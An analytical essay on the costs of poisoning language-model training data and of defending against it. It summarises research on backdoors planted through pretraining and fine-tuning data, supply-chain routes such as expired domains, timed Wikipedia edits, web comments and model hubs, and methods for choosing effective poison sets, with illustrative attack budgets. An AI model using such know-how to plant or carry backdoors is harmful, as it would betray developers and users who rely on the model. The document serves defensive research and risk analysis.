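# The costs of poisoning AI training data and of defending against it

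## How models are poisoned, and how to count the costs on each side

Data poisoning means adding or altering material in an AI model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can poison large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, at two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text by training on a collection, mostly from the public web, that is too large for any team of people to read. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it follows instructions or does a particular job.

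Poisoning training data seems to cost less than defending against it. An attacker needs to get only a modest amount of material into the data, while a defender has to worry about all of it. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer* that adversaries can often impose effects cheaply while defenders face high costs in detection, verification and restoration. Defenders probably do pay more, but whether defence is worth the cost depends on quantities that have little to do with what the attacker spends.

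### A backdoor from training to trigger

In the simplest example, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added training documents in which a set phrase came just before random text. The trained models wrote normally unless a prompt contained the phrase, which made them produce gibberish. The planted behaviour is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. As few as 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size.

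The researchers checked that the backdoor worked by comparing the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised the poisoned models' perplexity by more than 200. For most other backdoors, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues used this measure for a second backdoor, which switched a model from English to German. They also measured how often the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong, since an attacker wants the behaviour to stay hidden. A developer who tests such a model on ordinary prompts may well notice nothing wrong.

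Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor more harmful than one that produces gibberish. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With the trigger present, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts, where a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the command. As an illustration, a model that issues the command on 8% of single tries, each independent of the others, will do so at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time. This method is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but the result isn't comparable with a success rate per single try. On standard capability tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the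 unpoisoned one 58.3%, so the tests did not reveal the backdoor.

The trigger in that experiment was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes backdoors as requiring control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. With a trigger like this one, the victim supplies the input, so the attacker doesn't have to arrange or pay for it.

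### From web page to user

The model supply chain consists of data sources, dataset curators, developers, hubs where people publish models, fine-tuners, deployers and users.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces one route into training data, public comment sections, and identifies who controls each step. Site owners decide whether strangers can post. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many pretraining datasets draw on. Anyone who can post in those sections can insert poison. The site's owner or moderators could notice, but they lose nothing if a future model learns from a bad comment. Economists call a cost of this kind, which falls on other people, an externality.

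The crawler's operator controls the next gate, and the developer or dataset curator controls the one after that. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, which posted nothing on real sites, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Filters for language, repetition and quality then let through 5.5% of those. Multiplying the rates for all three gates gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set. Most of the loss comes from pages with no comment section; on pages that have one, the chance is nearer 4%. The filters screen for poor text, and poisoned text can be well written. They let through 7.2% of unaltered comment pages, so they removed those at almost the same rate as poisoned ones.

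A little evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb, a widely used public dataset, for pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of junk. Common Crawl had captured 53 of the maze's pages in the relevant period, and one had reached FineWeb. One page is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the 3.0% survival rate the researchers measured when they rebuilt the filtering process.

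Publishing a dataset as a list of web addresses creates another vulnerability. Some of the domains lapse, and NIST warns that an attacker can buy them and replace their content, for as little as $60 by one published estimate. Curators can guard against this by publishing a checksum, a short fingerprint of each original file that downloaders can check against the file they receive. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from several countries' cyber agencies, notes that checksums detect only changes made after publication, so a page that was already poisoned when the curator first fetched it will still match.

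Developers have the best view of the whole dataset and can test the finished model, but they are also exposed to insiders and suppliers. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) distinguishes three routes for poisoning at the fine-tuning stage: the fine-tuning data itself, a base model already poisoned by someone else, and the environment in which a developer records an agent's practice runs. The environment is easy to overlook. A developer who collects every record in-house can still end up with poisoned data if the websites or tools the agent practises on are hostile.

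Finished models often go to a model hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download and modify them. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, compare this with open-source software, likening training data to the outside code that a program depends on. The possible poisoners at a hub include the publisher, an impostor using a similar name, and anyone who gets into the publisher's account. They cite a search that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. The hub could detect a swapped file if publishers signed their models cryptographically, but fewer than 2% of models on the site carried signatures. A signature proves only who published the model, so it doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker or has unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

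Fine-tuners and deployers inherit any poisoning from earlier stages. NIST notes that researchers have found backdoors that survive later fine-tuning and even safety training. A fine-tuner's own dataset can also be poisoned. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US NSA and several partners, advises organisations to ask model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A developer who missed a backdoor can still honestly certify this, because the certification covers only known problems. Users can see a model misbehave if the trigger comes up, but they have no practical way to tell poisoning from an ordinary fault.

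So the people early in the chain who could see the poison mostly have little to lose from it, while those with the most to lose see only the model's behaviour. The map alone doesn't make clear which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which legal economics calls the "cheapest cost avoider".

### Malware in model files and text fed to a model in use

Writers often group data poisoning with two other attacks whose costs are different. One is malware in a model file. Some file formats let a publisher package executable code with the parameters, and the code runs when somebody loads the file, regardless of what the model has learned. NCSC-NZ treats this as a separate risk from data poisoning and from model poisoning, in which an attacker changes the parameters directly. A cheap defence against bundled code is to use a format that holds only parameters, which the agencies say rarely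 has significant downsides. Such a format doesn't protect against a backdoor, which is in the parameters themselves.

The other is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while it is working. NIST separates it from poisoning by what the attacker controls, which is training data in poisoning and material read at the time of use in prompt injection. Deleting the page ends a prompt injection but does not fix a model that has already trained on it. An attack can also combine both methods. Hu and colleagues tried one in which the trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent will read it, and the success rate in the largest model fell to 10.5%.

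### What each side weighs

The standard economic model of crime gives a rule for the attacker. An attack is worth making if

p·G > C + q·F

where p is the chance that it succeeds, G the gain if it does, C the outlay, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. The outlay should include the attacker's time, priced at what it would have earned elsewhere. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a backdoor would be worth $5,000 to an attacker and has a 10% chance of working. The outlay is $100, and there is a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty. The expected gain is $500 and the expected cost $200, so the attack goes ahead. If a filter cuts the chance of success to 3%, the expected gain drops to $150 and the attack no longer pays, although the attacker's outlay has not moved by a cent.

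The rule fits some attackers badly. A government that wants to sabotage a rival's systems may value success very highly and face no meaningful penalty. In that case, q·F is close to zero, and defenders can only try to change p and C.

A defender chooses how much to spend, D, so as to make the following total as small as possible:

D + π(D)·L

Here L is the loss from a successful attack, and π(D) is the chance of suffering one over some period, such as a year, when the defender spends D. Unlike the attacker's p, which is the chance that a single attempt works, π also depends on how many people try. The best level of spending is where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, or −π′(D)·L = 1.

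*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, contains the closest published model for the defender's side. They treat risk as probability times cost and ask when a firm should buy a model hardened against attack, given that hardened models tend to be less accurate. If a mistake costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, and training costs are ignored, the most accuracy a firm should give up is the ordinary model's accuracy times the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. They conclude that most firms should not buy one. Their formula is designed for manipulated inputs rather than poisoned data, and they accept that the answer can change where an attacker's errors cost far more than ordinary ones. A backdoor that runs commands on a customer's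 machine seems to be such a case.

### Three measures of the gap

People who say that defence costs more than attack may be using any of three measures. The cost ratio is what the defender spends at one point of the supply chain divided by what the attacker spends there. The marginal cost ratio is what the defender must spend to add one dollar to the attacker's cost. Cost relative to the loss at stake compares the cost of defence with the damage it prevents, regardless of what the attacker spends.

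The figures below are invented. They describe a developer who would lose $20 million from a successful attack.

| Defender's spending | Attacker's outlay | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | 5% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $200 | 1% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | $250 | 0.8% | $160,000 | $360,000 |

With the first $100,000 of defence, the cost ratio is 500. The marginal cost ratio is worse, at 1,000, because the money adds only $100 to the attacker's costs. The developer should still spend it, because it removes $800,000 of expected loss and costs half a percent of the sum at stake. The second $100,000 is a mistake because it prevents only $40,000 of expected loss, not because of its poor marginal cost ratio of 2,000.

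Military planners have argued for decades about how to compare the costs of attack and defence. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* calls it misleading to compare only the prices of the weapons, as in the widely reported case of the US Navy firing $2 million missiles at $2,000 Houthi drones, a cost ratio of 1,000. Shiffer (2024), in *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, argues that the cost of the defence should be compared with the value of the ships that survive and the sea lanes that stay open. The comparison of marginal costs goes back to Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, who said in 1985 that missile defences should be "cost effective at the margin", meaning cheap enough to expand that the other side has no incentive to build more missiles. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects to rejecting a defence just because it fails that test,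 since the test ignores the value of what the defence protects and assumes that the adversary can and will spend more.

Costlow is a former Pentagon missile defence official arguing for missile defence, but the point about value also applies to poisoning. The point about budgets does not, because an adversary may hesitate to buy more missiles, whereas hardly anyone with a reason to poison a model will stop because the price has gone from $100 to $200. Where attackers can adapt that cheaply, the marginal cost ratio is a good reason to think the 1% in the table may not stay at 1%.

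The cost ratio is also less informative for data poisoning than for drone defense, because a missile intercepts one drone while a filter screens the whole dataset against every attacker. If one attacker spends $200 trying to get past a developer's $100,000 filter, the ratio is 500. If 100 attackers each spend $200, it falls to 5, although the developer's spending hasn't changed.

Whether the filter in the table is worth buying depends on the 5% chance of a successful attack in the first row, which a developer has to guess in practice. If the true chance without any defence were 0.05%, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year and the same filter would be a waste of money, even though the cost ratio would be unchanged.

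## What it costs to poison pretraining data

The $60 estimate for lapsed domains comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker would get material into a training set and how much it would cost, whereas most earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker could alter the set and studied the effects.

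### Expired domains and timed edits

The vulnerable datasets were lists of image addresses with captions, and anyone who bought a lapsed domain could replace its images but not the captions. The researchers found that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. This amounts to about 40,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M, at roughly a tenth of a cent each. By the paper's main estimate, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in any one of the ten datasets studied, depending on the dataset. A table in the revised version, which adds three newer datasets, gives somewhat lower figures, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. Older datasets were easier to take over because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000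 in total.

Poisoning this small a share of a dataset can damage a model trained on it. The researchers swapped 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a similar test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as explicit more than 90% of the time. The researchers also bought a few of the expired domains and logged requests to them, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. Only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a squatter showing advertisements.

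The $60 cost of poisoning image datasets by buying domains doesn't apply to the text that language models learn from. Common Crawl and Wikipedia publish copies of the pages themselves, so buying a domain later doesn't change existing copies. Six of the image datasets have since published checksums.

Carlini and colleagues also studied a different attack, which poisons training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which later corrections don't change. The snapshots follow a public schedule and copy pages in a predictable order, so an attacker who edits a page shortly before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it. The researchers estimated from 18 months of past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles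 this way. Estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" acknowledges that limits on editing and blocks on IP addresses would probably keep an attacker from poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia, and that its estimate uses the best timing, chosen with hindsight. The estimate also allows the attacker only one try per article, which lowers it. But an attacker may need far less than 6.5%. If 250 pages are enough, and 6.5% of timed edits get through, the attacker has to make about 3,800 edits. Edits are free, so the attacker needs only the labour to make them, but risks a moderator noticing thousands of odd changes arriving together.

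### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. By that measure, larger models seem harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether share is the right measure, and the 250-document figure comes from their experiment.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, at sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio (tokens are the word fragments in which developers count text). They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three runs at each number.

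The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The gibberish backdoor worked about equally well in both, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. One plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. The attack failed when only 100 poisoned documents were used.

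Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so to test the backdoor that switches a model from English to German, the researchers resumed training a partly trained open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, and hardly on the share.

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the language-switch attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. The researchers fitted a formula in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly grows at all, but they warn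 that other formulas would fit the same data points.

When the researchers kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the backdoors' success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. They also tried a small imitation of safety training, in which they taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia this cut the success rate almost to zero, though I'd be wary of reading much into that result.

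The training targeted exactly the behaviour that the researchers had planted, and a real developer wouldn't know what to target. Still, Souly and colleagues say they have not shown an attack that survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Their 250 documents put a backdoor in a model that had not yet been made into a product.

### A backdoor that survives to the finished agent

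Hu and colleagues did follow the poison from pretraining through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Their main poisoning rate was 0.1%, or 100 million tokens per model. They then put the models through three rounds of clean post-training: fine-tuning on worked examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

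Clean post-training barely weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, with the file-path trigger, the share of prompts that produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries was 92.0% after the first round, 91.3% after the next and 92.7% at the end. Success also rose steeply with size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7in the largest. The success rates for single tries were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of poison, so the larger models seem to have been better at retaining it. Luck also played a large part, as three runs of the middle model ended anywhere between 24% and 84%.

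Smaller doses worked far less well. The researchers tested them in the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, using one run per dose. The run at 0.1% ended with a 20.0% success rate over 32 tries. The rate was 0.8% at a dose of 0.01% (50,000 documents) and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The researchers attributed the higher rate at the lower dose to noise. Per single try, 1.4% is about one success in 1,400. Without the trigger, the model never issued the command on the same tasks. A success rate of one in 1,400 would be of little use to an attacker who needs a particular victim on a particular day, but it could be enough against an agent that thousands of people use.

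With 250 documents, the command did not appear in any of five runs across the three model sizes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had already cautioned that a result about gibberish did not show that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model. The runs by Hu and colleagues support that caution, at least for small models and this kind of command.

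### The price of the text

Random gibberish costs practically nothing to produce. Hu and colleagues needed varied, readable documents, which they generated with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They don't report what this cost. The table below assumes an illustrative price of $10 per million generated tokens, and the totals are proportional to that price.

| Poison | Tokens | Illustrative cost of the text | Measured result |
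|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | $4.20 | Gibberish after the trigger, in models up to 13 billion parameters |
| 2,500 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | $5 | Attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts, over 32 tries |
| 0.1% of 100 billion tokens (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million | $1,000 | Attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts with a file-path trigger, 10.5% with a rare string |
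| 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion | $100,000 | Untested |

About $5 of text gets an attacker either a reliable backdoor that does something crude or a very unreliable one that does something dangerous. The price depends heavily on what the backdoor is meant to do and whether it has to survive post-training.

### Fixed count or fixed share

The table includes the last row because real training sets are much larger than the experimental ones. The scaling rule that Carlini and colleagues cite gives 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 500 billion parameters. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the poisoned text still costs $4.20 if a backdoor needs a fixed 250 documents, but it costs $100,000, nearly 24,000 times as much, if the backdoor needs a fixed 0.1% of the corpus.

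Many attackers could raise $100,000, but placing the documents would be harder. At the average length that Souly and colleagues used, 10 billion tokens is about 6 million documents, and an attacker would have to get all of them into one developer's training data.

There is good evidence that a simple backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents across the range that Souly and colleagues tested, from 6 billion to 260 billion training tokens. A 10-trillion-token corpus is 38 times the top of that range, which is nearly as large a proportional jump as the whole experiment covered. The rule may well hold at that size, but nobody has tested it.

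It's unclear whether the command-running backdoor requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues' main experiment can't distinguish the two, because it kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens. A few of their side runs did vary the corpus size. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a 20.8% success rate in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Taken at face value, this counts against a fixed number, since the larger model should have been the easier target. But these were single runs, and the results are too erratic to settle the question. In the main experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter model saw about ten times as many poisoned documents, yet none of its runs finished post-training with a success rate above 9.4%.

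An attacker who simply wants to make a model worse has to think in shares. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different fractions of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

ε is the poisoned share of tokens, and C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Under the usual smoothness assumptions, a should equal 2, because poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best setting for clean data, the error rises in proportion to the square of a small move. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because rare, extreme examples account for much of what a model learns, though for language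 models they offer this only as a hypothesis.

Whatever the exact value of the exponent a, general sabotage gets more expensive as datasets grow, even if planting a simple backdoor does not. For example, putting the same documents in a corpus ten times larger does a tenth of the damage if a is 1 and a hundredth if a is 2.

### What the low figures leave out

Souly and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, put their poison directly into the training data, but an outsider has to get it collected first. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% success rate for comments on random web pages. At that rate, 250 documents take roughly 190,000 attempts, and they give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for lower odds. Only about 6,300 of the 190,000 attempts would result in a posted comment. Automated tools can handle that volume. The roughly half a million documents behind the 92.7% result would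 take about 380 million attempts.

Even 190,000 attempts may be too few. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments are as effective as 250 long documents. If the total amount of text determines the effect, and a comment is about 50 tokens, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the final dataset and more than 6 million attempts. The simulation also left out any spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code, and it tested only one developer's filters.

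Other obstacles depend on the route and the type of poison. Attackers can use online advertisements to put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that the text of the ads never reached the training data. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. The backdoor with the best evidence that 250 documents are enough is the gibberish kind, so ordinary data preparation might destroy it.

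Testing whether the poison works adds to the attacker's costs. Hu and colleagues' largest model took four and a half days to pretrain on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, and post-training brings the total to about 1,800 chip-hours. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, one test at that scale would cost around $5,500, more than five times the illustrative price of the poison. An attacker could skip the test and rely on published results, but would have to guess whether they apply to a different model and different data.

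A rough budget for a 250-document attack shows how little the text matters. All of these figures are illustrative:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 420,000 tokens at $10 per million | $4 |
| Placement | 190,000 attempts at 1 cent each | $1,900 |
| One rehearsal | 1,800 chip-hours at $3 | $5,400 |
| Skilled labour | 200 hours at $75 | $15,000 |
| Total | | about $22,300 |

If one such campaign in ten succeeds, and each starts from scratch, the cost per success is about $223,000. In practice, a second campaign would be cheaper because the attacker could reuse the tools and the rehearsal. An insider who can add files directly to the dataset avoids the placement cost. The budget is still small for a government or a large criminal group, but it is much larger than $4 or $60.

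It is still unclear whether larger models retain more of the poison's effect. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite using poison that made models favour one company over another without a trigger. At a rate of 0.1%, the poison shifted the preferences of pretrained models by about 19 percentage points at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Perhaps a fixed command tied to a trigger is easier to retain than a general opinion because ordinary fine-tuning rarely affects it. The two studies also cover mostly different sizes, and neither tested a model close to frontier size. Many developers now follow pretraining with a stage that gives extra weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say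 its effect on poison is unknown.

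## What it costs to poison fine-tuning data and published models

Fine-tuning datasets are small, often a few thousand examples, so an attacker doesn't need the hundreds of thousands of attempts that poisoning through web comments would take. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which would fit on a few pages. The difficulty for an attacker is getting the examples into a dataset that someone else controls.

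A test of a different backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, produced a similar number. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The attack's success levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset or model size. GPT-3.5 was a partial exception, because it learned to agree to the request when the trigger appeared but tended not to produce the harmful content.

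### Getting into somebody else's dataset

Anyone can publish an instruction dataset (a collection of example requests and answers) on a model hub for free. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the text for 90 examples of 200 tokens each costs 18 cents. But the attacker needs a reputation, because a developer has to pick this dataset over thousands of others.

Popularity on a model hub may cost less to fake than it appears. In May 2026, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and carried password-stealing malware appeared among Hugging Face's top trending models with more than 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and a suspicion that the numbers had been inflated. If so, an attacker faked a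 top ranking in less than a day, though nobody has reported what this cost. The repository was for a model, but Hugging Face also shows downloads and likes for datasets.

Hired annotators, who write or rate examples for developers, already have access to fine-tuning data. Tan and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, or one who supplies the dataset. If an example takes, say, five minutes to write, 90 of them take seven and a half hours, and the developer pays the wages. The attacker therefore makes money, and the main deterrent is the chance of getting caught and punished, which depends on whether the developer records who wrote what. An outsider would have to get hired or bribe someone, and any estimate of the bribe's price would be a guess.

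Some developers train on ratings and conversations from their products, so anyone with an account can try to poison that data. The attacker needs labour and perhaps extra accounts. Tan and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that planted triggers through human-feedback data. Those experiments are hard to turn into a price because the attacker can't see which conversations the developer keeps, and companies rarely publish how they choose them.

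Fine-tuning services train a model on data that a customer uploads. An attacker can poison a customer's data by any of the routes above, or become a customer and use the service to rehearse an attack. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) rehearsed attacks this way on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter open-weight model that few attackers could run on their own machines. Their 200 training runs took about ten minutes of active chip time each, or 33 hours in all, and they never needed access to the model's parameters.

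### Which examples carry the poison

Those 200 runs were used to choose the poisoned examples. Earlier experimenters had mostly picked a fixed number of poisoned examples at random, assuming that one set of five or ten would work about as well as another. Muhamed and colleagues changed only which poisoned examples they used, keeping their number, the model, the clean data, the trigger and the planted behaviour constant. Across three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

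Finding a strong set takes a lot of compute because the only sure way to measure a set's strength is to fine-tune a model on it and test the result. Choosing nine of 900 candidates gives about 10²¹ possible sets. The researchers trained a small language model on the results of several hundred runs to predict how well a set would work, then fine-tuned and tested models only on the sets it ranked highest.

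They compared this with random choice and with influence-based methods, which estimate each example's separate effect on the model and add up these effects. The table gives success rates on the small version of the benchmark. The methods below the first row each had 1,500 training runs.

| How the set was chosen | Refusing ordinary requests | Printing a destructive command | Agreeing to harmful requests | Average |
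|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| At random, best of 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Leading influence-based method | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Learned selection | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

In the paper's main result, learned selection beat the strongest influence-based baselines by 30 percentage points on average, but it used 1,500 training runs while the baselines used ten each. With equal budgets, the gap is still 21 points. The table also shows that trying 1,500 random sets and keeping the best raises the average from 24% to 56%.

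Adding up the examples' separate effects works poorly because the examples interact. For the refusal backdoor, a set built up one example at a time had no effect with two examples, but worked 33% of the time with three and 76% of the time with four.

The experiment probably overstates how much selection would help in practice. The researchers deliberately used the smallest number of poisoned examples that worked at all, between two and five in the small benchmark, and the choice of examples matters most when there are so few. When they doubled the clean data, the strong sets' success rate fell to zero under the training method used for the search, though it reached 71% in individual runs under a more common method. Sets chosen on one Llama model beat random choice on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors, and on only four of nine for the third. An attacker who has to guess the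 victim's model and data can't count on the figures in the bottom row.

In a simulated shopping agent, the best of 750 random sets reached 84%, and learned selection raised this to 91%. The gain was larger on Kimi-K2.5, from 46% for the best random set to 72%, with just two poisoned examples. But the 72% is somewhat inflated because it is the best result among ten finalists on the test prompts themselves.

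### The search in dollars

Muhamed and colleagues put the computing for one small benchmark at about 76 GPU-hours (hours on a single AI chip), which fits their other figures, since 1,500 three-minute runs take 75 hours. They used Nvidia's H200, whose rental price has changed a lot. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a price of $6.88 an hour on 28 November, up almost 15% in a week. Downing's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (2026) reported that a company was paying $13,200 a month for four H200s, or about $4.50 per chip-hour.

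At those prices the search costs between $340 and $520. The researchers estimated $75 to $150, which would imply only $1 to $2 an hour if it refers to the same 76 hours. Using an older H100 chip, at the $2.95 an hour that EconoTimes gave for the same date, would reduce the cost to about $220 if the job fits in its smaller memory and takes no longer. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

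(The 250-document budget assumed $3 per H200-hour for its rehearsal. At $4.50 to $6.88, that rehearsal would cost $8,100 to $12,400 instead of $5,400.)

Larger targets cost more, but searching at a smaller scale limits the increase. In the full version of the benchmark, with about 900 to 1,000 clean examples and longer training, a single run took around 40 minutes. A search of 1,500 runs at that scale would take 1,000 chip-hours, or $4,500 to $6,900. The researchers searched at the small scale and made only about ten full-scale runs, which together took roughly 82 chip-hours and cost $370 to $560. The three backdoors had success rates of 80%, 69% and 58%, compared with 20%, 29% and 34% for the average random set.

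Choosing poisoned examples carefully lets an attacker use fewer of them, so the value of doing this depends on how much each additional example would cost to insert. Suppose five well-chosen examples work as well as 90 random ones. Paying $340 to $520 to search for those five then makes sense only if inserting each of the other 85 would cost the attacker more than about $4 to $6. An attacker who can insert only a handful of examples before a reviewer notices therefore has good reason to pay for the search, while a dishonest annotator who can write 90 in a day's work has little reason to.

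### What random tests miss

Developers and researchers often test a defence by planting a random set of poison and checking whether the backdoor takes hold. For the refusal backdoor, 82% of the random sets didn't work even once, so a developer who tried ten would still have about a 14% chance of seeing no effect from any of them. A few hundred dollars of searching finds a set that works 72% of the time, but a developer who had seen only failures would naturally conclude that the training process resists this backdoor.

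Muhamed and colleagues argue that a claim about vulnerability means little unless readers are told how much effort the attacker put into choosing the poison. The easiest improvement for a developer is to report the worst result from many random sets of poison as well as the average. Running the full search would be better, and the developer has an advantage there because it knows the model, the clean data and the training settings, which most attackers have to guess.

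The developer doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour, though, so it has to repeat the search for each combination it is worried about. Searching for 20 combinations, for example, would take about 1,520 chip-hours and cost $6,800 to $10,500. An attacker needs to search for only one, so the testing alone would cost the developer 20 times as much, although $10,500 is a small sum for a company that trains commercial models.

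It is unclear whether carefully chosen poison is also harder to catch. The researchers optimised their sets only for success and didn't test them against active defences. A filter that removes half of the poisoned examples might weaken a finely balanced set of four more than a random set of 90.

### Publishing an altered model

An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't need to get poison into someone else's dataset and can use as much of it as needed. Each 40-minute run in *Pick Your Poison*, which included fine-tuning and testing an 8-billion-parameter model, costs $3 to $5 at late-2026 prices. The attacker can also upload just an adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues point to earlier work in which a backdoor survived after a user merged a poisoned adapter with harmless ones.

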